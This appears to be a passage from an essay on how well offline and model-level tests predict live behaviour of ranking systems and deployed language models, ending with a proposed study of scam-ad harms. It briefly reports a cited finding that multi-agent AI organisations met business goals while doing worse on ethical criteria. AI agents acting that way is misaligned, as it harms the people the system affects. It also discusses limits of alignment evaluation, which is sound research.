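Offline tests predicted live results much better at Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of rankers for product search. In the live test, Amazon merged both rankers' results into one list and measured which ranker did better on purchases. Offline, the researchers scored the rankers on about two million recorded searches using 36 metrics. The best metrics predicted the live winner in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant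 live difference, and in 94% of all 114 pairs.

The best metrics gave a ranker credit when the products people had bought in that search were near the top. Metrics based on an estimate of how likely people were to buy each product did far worse. They picked the live winner in only 62% to 75% of all pairs, when guessing would get 50%. Yet they found a statistically significant offline difference between almost any two rankers, slightly more often than the best metrics did. So an offline test can show a statistically significant advantage for one model and still be wrong about the live winner a quarter of the time or more.

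The results from Amazon and Booking.com are compatible. Amazon compared rankers that all did the same job, while Booking.com combined results from many different tasks. Most pairs of Amazon's rankers clearly differed, and the best offline metrics counted purchases, as the live test did. Amazon also predicted only which ranker would win, which is easier than predicting by how much.

An offline test of one model can predict live results if the rest of the system affects every model's results about equally. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) tested algorithms on a log from a news site that had shown some visitors randomly chosen articles. It kept only the cases where the algorithm under test would have picked the article the visitor saw. The click rates estimated from those cases had a strong linear relationship with live click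 rates. The live site also applied business rules, but they affected the click rate almost equally however the site chose articles.

A ranking stack can easily break this condition. Suppose two rankers have offline click rates of 5% and 4%, and the later stages cut clicks by 20% for both. The live rates are 4% and 3.2%, so the offline test overstated both rates but put the rankers in the right order. If a policy filter removes more of the items that the first ranker places highly, the cuts might be 30% and 10%. The live rates are then 3.5% and 3.6%, so the ranker that did better offline does worse in production.

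How well a model's offline tests predict live results may also depend on how close its stage is to the final output. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline metrics generally tracked live revenue more closely at the pre-ranking stage than at the earlier matching stage, which retrieves the candidates. The study suggests that when several retrieval channels run in parallel, offline metrics track revenue closely only if one channel dominates. Otherwise, an improved channel may only supply items that the others would have found anyway.

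Companies can learn which offline metrics predict live results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a single model to serve several groups of shoppers at the German retailer OTTO, with a different balance of offline metrics for each group. They found significant links between offline metrics and live clicks, conversions and units sold. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports Airbnb's rule of thumb that a 0.3% offline gain is enough to expect a significant rise in bookings. But *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of the field, concludes that each business has to validate the link between offline metrics and live results for itself.

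Research on goals other than sales rarely includes live experiments. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys work on recommendations that reflect the full range of a user's interests, so that someone who watches 70% drama and 30% comedy gets roughly that mix. It found that 88% of the studies used offline tests and only one included a live experiment.

### The same model with different instructions

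For language models, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that the problem goes deeper than a poor choice of metric. They write the behaviour of a live system as

**B = f(M, S, C)**

M is the model. S is the scaffolding, meaning everything built around the model, such as the prompt, memory, retrieval and tools. C is the context, which includes the users, the task and any human oversight.

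Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant asked about a drug interaction. One hospital passes the question straight to the model, while another has the same model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The two systems behave differently, but no test of the model alone can distinguish between them. They call this non-identifiability.

They also had two outside coders score 16 well-known benchmarks on whether they measured each of eight properties that matter in conversation. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. Only one even partly measured whether users can steer how the model works. The researchers chose the eight properties themselves and admit that their list isn't neutral. The audit can't show how well the existing scores predict live behaviour, only what the benchmarks leave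 out.

In an experiment that comes closer to answering that question, researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders, who didn't know which prompt the model had received, scored from 0 to 2 how well each answer helped the user check it. The table gives the average scores for the 12 questions that left out important details.

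| Model | Plain prompt | Told to clarify first | Told to confirm a plan | Told to help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the last prompt, Claude got full marks on all twelve questions and GPT-4o's average did not change. A company that tested the models with the plain prompt would have picked Llama. If it then added the checking prompt to its product, its system would have been much worse than one built with Claude.

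Each average comes from only twelve transcripts, and Llama's differences weren't statistically significant. The scaffolding consisted of system prompts alone, and no real users took part. The zero effect for GPT-4o may also reflect these particular questions and prompts more than the model's general behavior. In an illustrative conversation elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-4o follows the checking prompt well, states its confidence and assumptions, and earns full marks.

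### What a model's score can still predict

Because of non-identifiability, a model's score can't determine how a live system behaves, but it can still be useful. Suppose the rest of a stack multiplies a model's rate of harmful answers by somewhere between 2 and 5, depending on the model. A model that fails 1% of tests will then fail 2% to 5% of the time in the live system, and one that fails 10% of tests will fail 20% to 50% of the time. The first model will certainly be safer, though we can't say exactly how safe. But if the second model fails only 2% of tests, its live range is 4% to 10%, which overlaps with the first model's, so the first could turn out to be less safe. In this example, we can be sure of the order only when one score is more than 2.5 times the other.

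The retrieval experiments are consistent with this. The models that An and colleagues tested kept much the same safety ranking, but one that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested fell from third safest of five to least safe.

A system can be better or worse than the model inside it, so Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they write that evidence from one level provides "only an upper bound" for claims about higher levels. Their own experiment contradicts this, since Claude scored 0.42 with a plain prompt and 2.00 with a better one. Nawal and colleagues also found that filtering finished answers made a system with retrieval safer than the bare model.

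There is also some evidence that alignment scores measure something stable. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who kept pushing. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in the others. The best model passed 90% of the scenarios and the worst 43%, a gap that would be hard to close with scaffolding. However, one language model judged all the answers, and its habits as a judge could make scores correlate across categories. Human raters mostly agreed with its scores, but often for different reasons. The study also compared test results only with other test results, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in deployment.

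In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (November 2026) makes a broader case against relying on tests of single models and argues that alignment doesn't generally compose. Well-behaved agents can form a group that behaves badly, and a well-behaved group can still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. In one experiment the paper cites, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

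Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the group's failures could come from flaws the agents already had. Großmann also reasons that if a group needs its own standard of alignment, the guarantee for the individual model hasn't carried over. That is right about guarantees, but it doesn't establish how often aligned models form misaligned groups. Some properties do carry over. For example, a ban on certain items still holds if every later stage only removes items.

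Großmann's point about scale is harder to answer. A system that fails once in a million answers would pass almost any test, but at a billion answers a day it would fail 1,000 times daily.

### Ways to measure the whole stack

An A/B test includes every stage and real users, so it avoids most of these problems, but it has trouble detecting rare harms. Suppose one view in 10,000 is of a scam ad, and a new ranker raises that rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level, a company needs about 4.3 million views in each group. If the rate is one in a million, the company needs about 430 million. These figures treat views as independent, and the real requirement is higher because one person accounts for many views.

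A large platform has that many views, but if it counts scams with its own classifier, the new ranker may promote the scams that the classifier misses.

A/B tests also assume that what happens in one group doesn't affect the other, as *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* explains. Harmful content often breaks this assumption. A hoax that a new ranker promotes in one group can spread to the other through reshares, so the test understates the difference between the rankers. When scammers move their spending from one group to the other, the test overstates it. A company can reduce both problems by assigning whole countries to each version, but then it has only a few dozen countries to compare.

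Vishwarupe and colleagues raise a different objection to relying on live tests. Companies usually measure clicks, retention and completed tasks, which show whether a product serves its owner's goals. An A/B test on those measures could favour an assistant whose answers nobody can check.

Measuring slow effects requires a long-running holdout, a group of users who don't get the changes for months or years. Facebook's experiment with quality terms needed one because the effect on activity reversed within two years. A holdout also measures the combined effect of many small launches, though it can't show which launch was responsible. It misses changes in what people post, because users in the holdout see posts by authors who have already adapted to the new ranking. Holdouts are also usually small, as LinkedIn's was, so they are poor at detecting rare harms.

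Switching off one stage shows how much that stage contributes, and would have exposed Facebook's broken demotions. But it can mislead when two stages catch the same things. Suppose two filters each catch the same 900 of 1,000 scam ads. Switching off either one changes nothing, because the other still removes all 900. A team that tested them one at a time could conclude that both were useless and remove them, and 900 more scam ads would run. To avoid this, the team needs four groups of users: one with both filters, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. Replaying logged scores with one component changed, as Google's researchers did, exposes nobody to harm, but it can't show how users would have reacted.

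Outside audits don't depend on the company's cooperation or its choice of what to measure. Auditors found large racial differences in who saw the same ad just by running paired ads. Rare harms are harder to measure because auditors see so little of the system. If they look at 1,000 randomly chosen posts and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a service that shows a billion posts a day, that would be three million harmful views. Auditors can find rare harms by searching where they are likely, for example with accounts that have clicked on scam ads, but they then can't estimate how common those harms are for everyone else.

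### A study that would measure predictive validity

A platform could measure how well its model-level tests predict harm by repeating Booking.com's comparison with more model versions and a different outcome. It would choose one component, such as the ad ranker, and one harm, such as views of scam ads, then compare 100 versions of that component with the current one. A study with 100 pairs can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.28, whereas one with 23 pairs can detect only correlations above about 0.55.

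The versions should include some that the usual tests would reject, since a study of only the best candidates would understate how useful the tests are. The platform shouldn't show users the output of a version it expects to be dangerous, but it can run that version in the background and record what it would have shown. Wilm and Normann's method of serving many groups with one adjustable model could supply some of the other versions without training each one separately. The study would also need some separately trained models, because these can fail in different ways.

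Before each live test, the team would give an outside body the version's scores on a fixed test set, a forecast of how much scam views would change, and the definition of a scam. It would also have to name its main metric in advance. Amazon tried 36 metrics, and a team with that many to choose from can usually find one that happens to fit the results.

Human reviewers would then measure the live rate without knowing which version had shown each ad. Reviewing a random sample would cost too much. Suppose 0.1% of ad views under the current ranker are views of scams, and a new version raises this to 0.12%. To detect the change, reviewers would have to check about 430,000 views from each version, or 86 million for the whole study.

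Comparing two versions only where they disagree, as Booking.com does, makes this practical. If the two versions show the same ad in 90% of slots, the whole rise has to come from the other 10%. If scams make up 0.1% of the shared slots, the rate in the remaining slots goes from 0.1% to 0.3%, and about 7,800 reviews per version are enough to detect that. The total falls to about 1.6 million reviews. The system has to calculate what both versions would show for every request, though each user sees only one. This method detects differences within a single request but misses slow effects, so a few versions should also run for months in separate groups.

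To test Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument directly, the company could run some of the versions twice, once with a strict policy filter and once with a looser one. If the scores predict scam views under one filter but not the other, the company would have to revalidate its tests whenever it changed the filter.

The forecasts also need a fair baseline. If 90 of the 100 versions reduce scam views, someone who always predicts a reduction is right 90% of the time without looking at any scores. The platform should estimate the relationship between scores and scam views from the first 50 versions and check it on the next 50, because changes elsewhere in the system could weaken it within months.

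Even this study couldn't validate tests for the rarest harms. If a harm happens once in 100 million views, 100 versions won't produce enough cases to compare. The platform would have to count a more common warning sign, such as threats that users report, and show that the sign predicts the harm.
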